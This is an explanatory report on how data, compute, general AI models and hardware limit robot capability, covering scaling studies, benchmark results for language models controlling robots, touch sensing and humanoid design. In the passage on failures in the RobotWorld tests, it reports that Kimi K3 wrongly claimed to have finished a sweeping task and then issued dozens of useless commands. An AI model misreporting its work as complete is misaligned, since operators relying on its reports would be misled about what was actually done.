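Here *D* is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, and *L* is the model's error in predicting the next action after fine-tuning on a task. *D*c and *α* are constants that engineers estimate from smaller experiments. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−*α*). If *α* were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. More data always helps under such a law, but each further improvement takes more data than the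 last.

Generalist AI pretrained GEN-0, the predecessor of GEN-1, on 270,000 hours, or 31 years, of handling data. Goldberg's estimate only three months earlier was one year, although much of the difference may come from counting devices other than robots. Generalist AI also pretrained models on different shares of the data and fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced the error on all 16.

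A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish more tasks, so Generalist AI also ran blind comparisons on real robots. More pretraining led to higher success rates after 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, required the full pretraining set and over 550 hours of task data, so pretraining hadn't replaced practice on specific tasks, though GEN-1 later reached a similar success rate with about an hour of data per task.

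*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* likewise reports that models that predicted movements better after pretraining completed more tasks in unfamiliar rooms. After fine-tuning on an average of less than ten hours of data per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of trials on four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5. These results are stronger evidence than Figure's scaling law, which covers only prediction error. Both companies tested their own models, so the existence of the gains is more certain than their size.

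Generalist AI's results suggest that data still limits robotics, although one section of its post is titled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". If error is still falling as data grows, a company with more data would have a better robot. But a company can now buy more data and roughly predict the benefit.

Model size and the choice of data also matter. GEN-0 models with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Generalist AI also compared eight pretraining sets and found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. On dexterity tasks, the worst set led to about 5% more error than the best. With *α* at 0.1, making up that difference would take over 50% more data.

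### When mixing data helps

Few companies have enough recordings of their own robot, so most add data from elsewhere. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues, tested which additions help. The team, mostly from the Toyota Research Institute, started with 523 hours of data from its own robots and simulations. It added 1,150 hours from other robots, 2,271 hours of first-person human video, and 50 million examples pairing images with language. It then compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones.

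None of the additions significantly changed how well the robot did familiar tasks in familiar conditions. But image-and-language data, written descriptions of the robot's movements and data from other robots all helped with altered scenes, unfamiliar tasks and reworded instructions. Combining the useful kinds raised success on new simulated tasks by more than a third, to 72.6%. The model trained on this combination was then fine-tuned on three long real-world tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and completed 90.2% of the work on average, counting partial progress. Models without the additions often failed at precise steps such as fitting a cap on a bottle.

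Whether human video helped depended on how the team used it. Having a language model describe the motions in words improved the robot's handling of new objects and instructions. Using software to compress the changes between frames into codes that stood for actions helped only when robot data was scarce. The robot apparently learned from the videos what things are and what people do with them, but little about how to move. Lin and colleagues did not try tracking the fingers, which might extract more information. They also used less human video than Index took in every half hour at its October rate.

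Adding data from more kinds of robot can also make a model perform worse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, pretrained the same VLA on four increasingly varied data mixtures, then fine-tuned it on RoboCasa's 24 simulated kitchen tasks.

| Pretraining data | Success rate on RoboCasa |
|---|---|
| No robot pretraining | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection from many robots | 54.7% |
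| OXE and other real robots | 48.8% |
| The above and simulated robots | 49.6% |
| The above and data recorded as joint angles | 50.0% |

Pretraining on any of the data mixtures was better than no pretraining, but the smallest mixture worked best. A second simulated benchmark gave a similar result. In blind tests on a real arm, all the pretrained models beat the one without pretraining, but adding simulated data worsened performance on several tasks.

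Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between robots with different bodies. A command that moves one gripper forward may move another sideways if the two robots measure position from different points. They found that pretraining transferred best in simulation when the model represented each movement relative to the gripper's own position and orientation, but on the real arm this worked no better than measuring from a fixed point.

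Dilution of the OXE data could be another cause. The full mixture held about 180 million examples, but 240,000 training steps with 256 examples each cover only 61 million. If every mixture got the same number of steps, each added dataset reduced the share of training spent on OXE, which includes many recordings of the type of arm used in the real tests. A longer training run might have recovered some of the lost performance.

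The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The data from other robots that helped Lin's team was a selection from OXE, the collection that also worked best for Wang's team. Lin's team benefited most when they used it early and then trained only on data from their own robot. Both results suggest that adding compatible data in a deliberate order works better than pooling everything available. They also mean that the total hours in all the world's robot datasets overstate how much any one robot can learn from them.

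### Is computing the bottleneck?

Comparing trends as of August 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest robot manipulation models typically used about 1% as much computing for training as leading AI models in other fields. That figure includes the training of any image-and-text model that the robot model was built on. Robot-specific training used much less computing: the largest example Epoch AI found, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, took about 10²³ operations. Training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as many.

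The 1% figure is more than a year old and may no longer hold. It was also uncertain at the time, because Epoch AI left out models whose computing it could not estimate, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. That model builds on Gemini, a much larger general model, and Epoch AI's counting rule would include the computing used to train Gemini. The gap in robot-specific training will probably last longer, because it was much wider.

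Epoch AI reasons that several of the laboratories behind the best robot models also train far larger models of other kinds, so they could have spent more on robots and something else must have held them back. It names scarce data as a key constraint, based on conversations with experts and public commentary, and adds that hardware may play a role. Another plausible reason is that robots can't wait long for their next movement, which favours small models that take less computing to train. But GEN-0's smallest models stopped benefiting from more data, so companies with very large datasets will probably need larger models too.

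If data has been the main constraint, a company that finds much more of it should start buying computing, as Figure has. 科创板日报 reports a $3.5 billion deal with the cloud company Nscale for up to 100,000 NVIDIA processors. Epoch AI expects that robots could improve quickly once the constraints ease, because so much computing is available. Adcock said a new model, trained on Figure's largest dataset so far, had behaved in ways he had never seen from a robot, but he gave no measurements. The new processors are due in the second half of 2027, so Index could grow for most of a year before Figure can train on it at that scale.

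## Can a smarter general AI model make a robot capable?

If a general AI model could run a robot without years of recorded movement data, companies could avoid much of the cost of collecting it. Binder assumes a model could do something close to this when he argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

General AI could lead to capable robots in three ways. A model can itself control the robot, either by sending commands or by writing a program that sends them. It can be the starting point or the planner for a learned policy that controls the robot's movements. Or it can speed up the research that produces better policies and machines.

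### Models that control robots directly

In August 2025 Anthropic split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams that programmed four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team that could use Claude, the company's AI model, took about half as long as the other team. Claude could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

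Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* on a repeat of the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands, and the model did the rest. It finished four tasks in under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the other team. Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve its models at robotics, so the gain came from general training.

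Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It walked the robot around behind the ball, but bringing the ball back requires seeing where each nudge sent it and adjusting the next one. People could do this with a handheld controller, but none of the original teams wrote a program that could. A more experienced researcher later wrote one that worked, so Ilie and colleagues expect current models to succeed with more time and support.

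Google's model Gemini 4 Argon learned a harder physical skill. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to put drink cans in a pedal bin. Spot has to balance on three legs while it presses the pedal with the fourth. Argon built a copy of the bin in the physics simulator MuJoCo and practised there before using the real one. Google's engineers helped by telling Argon in the prompt to use an existing set of Spot skills and to have two other AI agents check the positions of the foot and the hand. Rao gives no success rate.

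Argon also scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical and spatial problems, and Google says no other frontier model did better. No robot moves during the test, so it can't measure grip, balance or reaction time. It is also a poor guide to how models rank as robot controllers. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Argon came last of four leading general models in a simulated robot contest. All four beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but a specialised policy beat all four at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

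### Where direct control works and where it fails

The most thorough tests concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The following week, an OpenAI employee used it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Three more systematic sets of results come from the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), and tests described in Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

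| Task | Setting | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Picking, placing and stacking with one arm | Simulation | 49 of 50 |
| Picking and placing rigid objects | Real robots | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth | Real arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching | Real wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot | Robot arm | 2 of 20 |
| Inserting a plug | Three real set-ups | 0 of 11 |
| Shifting and turning a cylinder within one hand | Simulation | 0 of 5 |
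| Walking an obstacle course by specifying the motion of every joint | Simulation | 0 of 5 |

Astra is reliable when it only has to decide where the gripper should go, because ordinary software can work out the joint angles. It does badly when success depends on contact or on coordinating many joints. On the RoboDojo benchmark, its success rate fell from 15.6% to 9.7% when it had to specify the joint angles itself.

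Astra can also move a camera to get a better view, a skill that robots rarely learn from imitation. When a two-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, the arm holding the stem blocked its own camera's view of the opening. Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see into the vase, then inserted the flower. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* explains that teleoperators seldom demonstrate this, because they usually watch the scene with their own eyes.

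Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of abilities with RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks. These include stacking blocks, parking a vehicle, keeping a robot upright after a shove and juggling a ball with a drone. Five general models each attempted every task once, and software checked the physical result instead of relying on the model's report.

| Model | Tasks completed, out of 84 |
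|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 |

Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be luck. Astra completed eight tasks that Opus 5.5 did not, and Opus 5.5 completed five that Astra did not. Thirteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. The gap between these two models and the other three is much larger, which suggests that more capable general models tend to be better at running robots. But no model completed any of the remaining 63 tasks.

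Many of the failures had little to do with dexterity. Kimi K3 knocked over the bottle it was supposed to pour from and spent most of the trial trying to pick it up. In another task it wrongly reported that it had finished sweeping up some blocks, then issued 69 more commands that only raised or lowered an empty arm. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that Claude models often misread their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Better general models could plausibly fix such mistakes. The scores may also understate what the models can do, because Yang and colleagues switched off an option that lets a model write a program to react at every control step.

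Newer models do better on some tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 trials. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in a combined 90 attempts, the models tested put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. Figure's learned policy had filled a real dishwasher at least once ten months earlier.

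### The price of slow thinking

In most of these tests, the simulator waits while the model computes, which hides a serious weakness in speed. In Galbot's obstacle course, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to Astra at an average of almost 40 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. That is more than 300 times too slow for real time. Huxiu reports that when someone had Astra control a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds.

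Extra time also inflates scores. On RoboDojo, where the best learned policy in July succeeded in 8.8% of trials and human operators in 76%, Astra reached 81.9%. It had studied demonstrations of most of the tasks and could take up to ten times the usual number of steps, which gave it time to notice mistakes and try again. An average attempt took more than three hours. A real robot can't always keep retrying, because failed attempts can spill liquids, strain motors and set off safety stops.

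A model can avoid the delay by writing a program in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on a two-armed robot that attempted eight tasks, 30 times each, using programs developed with Opus 5.5. The robot succeeded in 92.1% of the trials. The model wasn't used during the trials, so its speed didn't matter.

This is close to traditional robot programming, with AI in place of the technician. A program can handle only situations its author foresaw, so this approach is better suited to a workbench than a family kitchen. It could still be valuable, because programming and integration make up more than half the cost of a typical robot application.

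### A slow planner with a fast policy

A general model can also work with a learned policy that controls the robot's movements. Most VLAs start from a general image-and-text model, as RT-2 did in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls RT-2's release robotics' "GPT-3 moment". A separate model can handle planning while the policy runs. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its robots for planning, and that Elon Musk expects the language model Grok to direct Tesla's humanoid, Optimus.

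Such a model can track a robot's progress through a task, as NVIDIA's planner, Vesta, does for a policy called GR00T N1.6. Alone, GR00T can't put exactly three pieces of fruit in a bowl, because it has no memory of how many it has already put there. Vesta keeps selected past images and a written list of finished subtasks. It uses them to describe the scene, assess progress and write the next subtask, which GR00T carries out.

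NVIDIA tested the pair on a real two-armed robot with three tasks: counting fruit, finding an object and remembering candy. Vesta raised the average success rate by 38.3% compared with GR00T alone, and by 25% compared with Qwen3-VL, the general model from which NVIDIA built it. NVIDIA chose tasks that were bound to be hard for a policy without memory, so the gain over GR00T alone is weak evidence about tasks where the difficulty is grip. The comparison with Qwen3-VL is more informative. The two models score almost the same on ERQA (44.9 and 44.8), but Vesta was a much better planner, which is further evidence against using ERQA as a guide to robot performance.

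If the policy's movements are the problem, better plans alone may not help. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* combined Astra with π0.5 in several ways on RoboDojo.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra checks π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
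| Astra checks the movements and has studied demonstrations | 54.2% |

Subgoals made no useful difference, but checking and correcting the movements did. Astra doesn't have to correct many. In the Galbot Team's version, 86% of the movements came straight from π0.5, and the two models together succeeded in 24 of 50 trials, compared with 13 for Astra alone. But both kinds of supervision are expensive. The Galbot Team's version used about 12.5 million tokens per trial, which would cost around $12 at a rough price of $1 per million.

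The learned policy helps most with tasks it was trained on. In simulated kitchens, Galbot's team tested π0.5, Astra and the two combined, giving each 25 trials of single-step tasks from π0.5's training and 25 of multi-step tasks that its training had not included. On the familiar tasks, π0.5 succeeded 13 times and Astra seven. On the unfamiliar ones, π0.5 succeeded once, Astra 14 times and the combination nine. A smarter model therefore seems to contribute most in tasks nobody has demonstrated, where learned policies are weakest. But adding a policy that wasn't trained on the task can make the model perform worse.

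### What automated researchers could speed up

Even a model that never controls a robot could help build better robots. Much robotics research happens on computers, and general models can already do parts of it.

A smarter general model could help with labelling. When Physical Intelligence improved its policies through practice, people had to judge each attempt. Rao describes Argon using recordings to label what the hands did and estimate how close the robot was to finishing at each moment. Such estimates could also help with reward design, or deciding how to score a robot's actions during reinforcement learning.

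Models can build simulators too. Argon reconstructs scenes from a robot's cameras, first-person video or a sketch on paper. Huxiu describes a researcher who gave Astra recordings of a real robot. Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene and set its physical parameters, so the researcher could replay the robot's movements in simulation. This removes much of the work of building scenes by hand. But simulated plates may not slip the way wet plates do, so someone must still compare the simulation with real contact.

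Automated researchers could also design better learning algorithms. But Inference Magazine points out that researchers eventually have to test a new robot policy on a robot, whereas they can test a new language model entirely on a computer.

Suppose a project spends half its time on programming and analysis and half on physical trials. If AI makes the programming and analysis 20 times faster, roughly the speed-up in Project Fetch, the whole project goes only 1.9 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

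More robots can shorten the trials. The 20 hours of flawless dishwasher runs needed to demonstrate 99% reliability would take one hour on 20 robots. Wear tests are harder to speed up. Finding out whether a touch sensor survives a month of intense use takes about a month, however many sensors engineers test. Inference Magazine expects capable AI to reduce the number of such rounds of testing by proposing better designs, but not to eliminate them.

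### Is motor control just another skill?

A reader of Inference Magazine objected that a sufficiently intelligent AI wouldn't need to wait for this research. People learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot within hours, so such an AI should be able to do the same.

The objection is strong because teleoperating a robot is itself a remote job. An AI that can do every remote job can do this one, so Binder's premise is true almost by definition. But this also makes the condition harder to meet, because an AI could replace accountants and programmers years before it could fold a shirt through a pair of robot arms, and until then it couldn't do every remote job. The argument also only justifies expecting what a skilled teleoperator can achieve with the same machine, which was about 80% for folding a T-shirt with large industrial arms.

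Researchers disagree about whether the training that makes models better at office work will also give them fast motor control. Yang and colleagues cite an exchange about Astra in which Jitendra Malik questioned whether picking things up and putting them down shows any competence in dexterity or dynamics. Phillip Isola and Max Fu emphasised what a model could do with controllers and other robotics tools.

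The case for Malik's doubt is that web text and video leave out grip forces and motor commands. Galbot's results fit this explanation. When a simulated hand had to keep a cylinder turning, a small policy trained for that task kept it on target 77% of the time, while Astra did so 0.5% of the time. Astra also couldn't produce a working gait on the obstacle course. Slowness can't explain the failures there, because the simulator paused during every call to Astra.

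Those who agree with Isola and Fu can reply that the model doesn't need to produce the gait. Astra made a real Unitree G1 turn and walk in all three trials when it sent directions to the manufacturer's balance controller. This is a good answer for walking, where reliable controllers exist, but a weaker one for hands. Nobody has a controller that can manipulate arbitrary objects on command, and building one may require the data that general models lack.

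Recent progress favours the optimists. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking. Performance on precision tasks also improved sharply, after a year of no measurable progress. Playground sells evaluations, so it benefits from interest in such rankings. It also notes that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

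Tests could produce evidence against either view. The optimists' view would be weaker if the next few generations of general models kept improving at reasoning and office work but still couldn't insert a plug or turn an object in one hand, even with unlimited time to compute. If a model trained without robot recordings matched a specialised policy at such tasks, on a real robot and at normal speed, that would count against the sceptics. This second test will become harder to run if AI companies add robot data to their general models, because outsiders often don't know what a model was trained on.

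## What do robot bodies lack, and must they be human-shaped?

Even an AI with excellent motor skills is limited by its robot body. Binder thinks existing hardware is good enough. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that humanoids will not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because video leaves out touch, and nobody has built a robot hand that feels nearly as much as a human one. Brooks's companies have made robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in the argument.

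### What a hand feels

According to Brooks, the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture. Others detect the vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Muscles and tendons have their own sensors for stretch and force.

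Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn another one the right way round. She takes four times as long, even though she can still see, move her fingers normally and feel with the rest of her hand.

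Brooks argues that neural networks mastered speech, images and text only because engineers already knew how to prepare the data. Speech software divides sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep compressed voices intelligible. Image networks use a layout modeled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and language models start from tokens. Nobody has comparable methods for recording, storing and replaying touch.

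The point about preparation has become less convincing because newer networks need less of it. The transformer in π0.5, for example, cuts pictures into patches and learns most of the rest. The point about missing information is harder to answer. One of Brooks's readers objected that language models mastered language without access to the things that words refer to. But a language model learns from text and produces text, whereas a robot hand has to produce forces, which video hardly records.

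Robots can get this information in other ways, such as by practising with touch sensors. Brooks praises a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that has a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, its sensors record each contact, and the wearer feels resistance at the joints. Brooks told another reader that he objects only to relying on ordinary cameras alone.

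### Working without touch

The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match. The experiment shows that losing touch makes a person slower, at least when they have had little time to adapt, but not that it makes the task impossible. When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful because they can work around the clock, Brooks replied that speed was not his point and that the robots would not learn the tasks at all. If lacking touch only made a robot four times slower than a person, it could still do 42 hours of human work in a 168-hour week, about as much as one full-time employee.

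Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He also described a task that cameras can't easily solve: reaching into the pocket of a bag, recognising the objects inside by touch, and pulling out the right one.

Binder points to split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable. Amputees farm and weld with them, so a lot of skilled work doesn't need human-like fingers. The hooks are weaker evidence that this work doesn't need touch, because the wearer usually opens the hook by pulling the cable with a shoulder and can feel some of the tension. Many wearers also have an intact hand for the delicate part of the job.

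Learned policies have also achieved more without touch than Brooks's essay suggests. It quotes Benjie Holson, Brooks's colleague, who guessed from videos that robots were precise to about one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold towels but not to turn a key, which Physical Intelligence's camera-guided grippers have since done. Figure's home trial is weaker evidence about whether robots need touch, because chores such as folding towels need little force, as Holson explains, and a camera can show whether the grip is good.

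Figure, which Brooks criticised for relying on video, has since added touch. It reports that its robot's fingertips can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip, and that cameras in the palms can see objects that the fingers hide from the cameras in its head. With these sensors, Helix 02 has unscrewed a bottle cap, taken a single pill out of an organiser and pushed exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe, handling that Figure says was "previously out of reach". This supports Brooks on the value of touch, but it also suggests that companies can add useful touch sensing long before they match a human hand. The demonstrations don't show how often the robot fails.

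### The teleoperation test

Having a person control a robot remotely can help show whether its body or its control system limits what it can do. If the operator can do a task through the robot, the hardware is good enough for that task, and an AI with the same images and commands could in principle do it too. Binder's examples include underwater structures that people have built with remote-controlled submersibles. On RoboDojo's real robots, operators could plug in a charger, but the best policy could not. Operators usually can't feel what the gripper is touching, so the policy's failure probably had more to do with control than with missing sensors.

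But a successful trial doesn't show that the work is fast enough to be worth doing. Binder himself writes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. That is partly because the operator still has to be paid, and an AI would remove that expense. But if the robot also slows the work down, replacing the operator won't fix that. A fair test would time the same worker doing the job by hand and then through the robot.

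An unsuccessful trial proves even less, because the problem may be the interface between the operator and the robot. Holson notes that operators struggle to do much more with robot fingers than open and close them. An AI could command every joint separately and read the fingertip sensors directly. So the expert operators who folded shirts with large industrial arms may not have reached the limit of what those arms can do.

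The test also doesn't measure wear. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the winning pair of robot hands picked up a screwdriver and fastened 18 screws in under five minutes, according to People's Daily Online's *Getting a grip* (2026). That is an average of less than 17 seconds per screw. The hands could clearly use an ordinary tool, whether a person or a policy controlled them, but a factory would also want to know whether they could still do so after a million screws.

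### Motors, gears and skin

Most robot joints contain an electric motor, a set of gears and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. Atlas, the humanoid made by Boston Dynamics, used to have hydraulic actuators, which move joints with pressurised fluid. Drives & Controls describes a video in which the fluid gushes out after accidents. Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic version in 2024 and replaced it with an electric one.

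Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, while a robot's joints must move slowly with high torque. Holding a 2-kilogram pan 60 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 12 newton-metres, ignoring the weight of the arm. A motor that produces 0.24 newton-metres can supply this through gears that reduce its speed by a factor of 50, if friction is negligible.

The gears also make the motor's resistance to being sped up or slowed down seem 50², or 2,500, times as large to anything that pushes on the arm. This makes the joint stiff when it hits something and the motor a poor gauge of the force at the hand. With lower gearing and less friction, an outside force can push the joint back, and the motor's current shows roughly how hard it is pushing. Engineers call such a joint backdrivable. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Atlas's latest hand has backdrivable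 joints. Brooks argues that measuring force at the motors isn't enough, because some sensing has to happen in the skin.

Heat also limits how hard a joint can work. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. The motor heats up even when a robot is just holding a pan in place. This may be one reason why Boston Dynamics gives Atlas a maximum load of 50 kilograms but advertises 30 for repeated lifts. If the motors had to support only the load, lifting 50 kilograms would produce 2.8 times as much heat as lifting 30. Heat is a particular problem for finger motors, which are small and have little surface from which to lose it.

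Designers can put the finger motors in the forearm and run cables to the fingers, like tendons. This keeps the fingers slim, but cables can stretch and fray. Putting the motors in the joints avoids the cables but makes the fingers thicker. Some soft hands use air pressure instead. *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands* (Ma, 2025) describes fabric bellows rated for millions of cycles. A hand that closed every ten seconds, day and night, would complete about three million cycles a year.

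A typical touch sensor lies under a soft skin and changes its electrical resistance or capacitance when something presses on it. Other designs place a tiny camera behind a gel and track how the surface deforms. Figure's three grams is a measure of sensitivity, the smallest force a fingertip can detect. It doesn't measure resolution, which is how precisely the fingertip can locate that force. Feeling an edge takes many sensing points close together, and detecting slip takes fast readings or a measurement of sideways force. The skin must also survive rubbing against everything the robot handles.

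### Why Atlas has no little finger

Alberto Rodriguez, who directs Atlas's behaviour at Boston Dynamics, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* by the journalist Dave Lee (2026). According to the IEEE Spectrum article, robot hands with everything squeezed into the size of a human hand are fragile, expensive or both, and for now are good only for research and demonstrations. Brooks also writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robots instead have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s.

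Atlas's previous hand had three fingers, including the thumb. According to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*, it had seven motors, two for each finger and an extra one for the thumb. Rodriguez told Popular Science, in *Robot hands are becoming more human*, that the hand could grasp almost anything. But using a drill is harder than grasping one, because the hand must hold the drill and pull its trigger at the same time.

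The hand that Boston Dynamics introduced in October 2026 can turn an object within its grasp or catch one that is slipping, according to Фокин (2026), in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*. It has four fingers and 13 degrees of freedom. To decide whether to add a fifth finger, employees spent a day with their little fingers fastened to their ring fingers and noted what they could no longer do. They concluded that the benefit didn't justify three more motors. The motors are replaceable modules in the joints, and the hand is slightly larger than an average person's.

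Having three fewer motors in each hand makes breakdowns less frequent. For a rough estimate, suppose each finger motor runs for 10,000 hours on average before failing, and that failures are independent and equally likely at any time. With 26 motors in two hands, one would fail about every 385 hours, or 16 days of continuous work. Adding a little finger to each hand would bring the total to 32 motors, and one would fail about every 13 days.

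More joints don't guarantee more dexterity either. Google DeepMind demonstrated Gemini Robotics 2 with a 22-joint hand, but Constantin (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that the company's own figures show its robots are still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

The rest of the body is further along. Boston Dynamics published most of these figures when it launched the production version of Atlas, and its press announcement gives the number of joints and the maximum load.

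| Measure | Production Atlas |
|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 56 |
| Height and reach | 1.9 m and 2.3 m |
| Load | Up to 50 kg, or 30 kg repeatedly |
| Battery life | 4 hours in typical use |
| Battery swap | Under 3 minutes, without human help |
| Replacing a limb | Under 5 minutes |
| Operating temperature | −20 to 40°C |
| Time between failures | Not in the launch announcement |

Batteries are a minor obstacle in a factory, where swapping them would take only about 1% of the robot's time. They matter more on a building site without a charging station. Quick repairs can make up for frequent failures, but only if spare parts are cheap. A $5,000 hand that lasts 1,000 hours adds $5 to the cost of every hour's work, while one that lasts 10,000 hours adds 50 cents. A buyer can't estimate this cost without knowing the time between failures.

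In an interview in Koetsier's *Boston Dynamics*, Rodriguez explains why AI is now the main bottleneck for humanoids. Gill Pratt, who runs the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), also credits humanoids' recent progress to better AI, according to TRI's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*. This is compatible with Rodriguez's complaint about hands, because AI mostly limits which tasks a robot can do, while the hands limit how long it can keep doing them and how much that costs.

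### Legs, wheels and fixed arms

Humanoids appeal to their makers because, as a Boston Dynamics executive says in the company's *Our robotic future*, "The world is built around humans." A robot of roughly human size and shape can climb stairs, squeeze between shelves and use tools made for hands. Boston Dynamics says customers won't have to modify their buildings for Atlas. Legs and hips can also help with the work. When Helix 02's hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

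Figure's chief executive, quoted by Brooks, argues that without one humanoid that can do millions of tasks, we would need millions of kinds of robot, each built for a single task. A single design is cheaper to mass-produce, and skills learned for one job can help with the next. Figure also argues that video of people is easier to use when the robot's cameras and limbs are arranged like a person's.

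None of this requires an exact copy of the human body. SlashGear's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Just Got A Major Upgrade* reports that Robert Playter, then the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said engineers should not limit robots to what people can do. The company's Atlas robot can reverse direction without turning its feet because its joints turn all the way round.

Standing on two legs makes lifting harder. Suppose a 90-kilogram robot holds a 30-kilogram box 60 centimetres in front of its ankles. The combined centre of mass moves forward by 15 centimetres (30 × 60 / 120), almost to the toes of a human-sized foot, so the robot has to lean back. A wheeled base that extends 30 centimetres forward would leave 15 centimetres to spare. A robot on that base would also stay upright if the power failed, whereas a humanoid can fall on someone.

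Legs also use more energy than wheels. A wheeled robot needs almost no energy to stand still. People store energy in their tendons at each step and reuse it in the next. Brooks notes that most humanoids instead have stiff bodies and powerful motors that constantly correct their balance. Agility Robotics built fibreglass springs into early versions of its humanoid, Digit, but now imitates the springs with motors.

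| Body | Stability | Energy | Cost | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs and two arms | Needs constant balancing | Highest for moving on flat ground | About 12 motors for the legs | Stairs, steps and narrow spaces |
| Four legs and an arm | Can stand on three legs | Motors must support the body | About 12 motors for the legs | Stairs and rough ground, but often with a low reach |
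| Wheels and one or two arms | Stays upright without power | Low on flat floors | A few motors for the base | Flat floors and ramps |
| Fixed arm | Bolted down | None for travel | No base to buy | Only work that comes to it |

The extra cost of legs is falling. Binder reports that Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for around $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for the full-sized Optimus. At those prices, the upkeep of the leg motors may matter more than their purchase price. Four legs are steadier than two, but handling furniture is still difficult. Фокин also reports that a four-legged robot with an arm on its back moved chairs and a small table in 40 of 58 real trials, compared with a 94% success rate for chairs in simulation.

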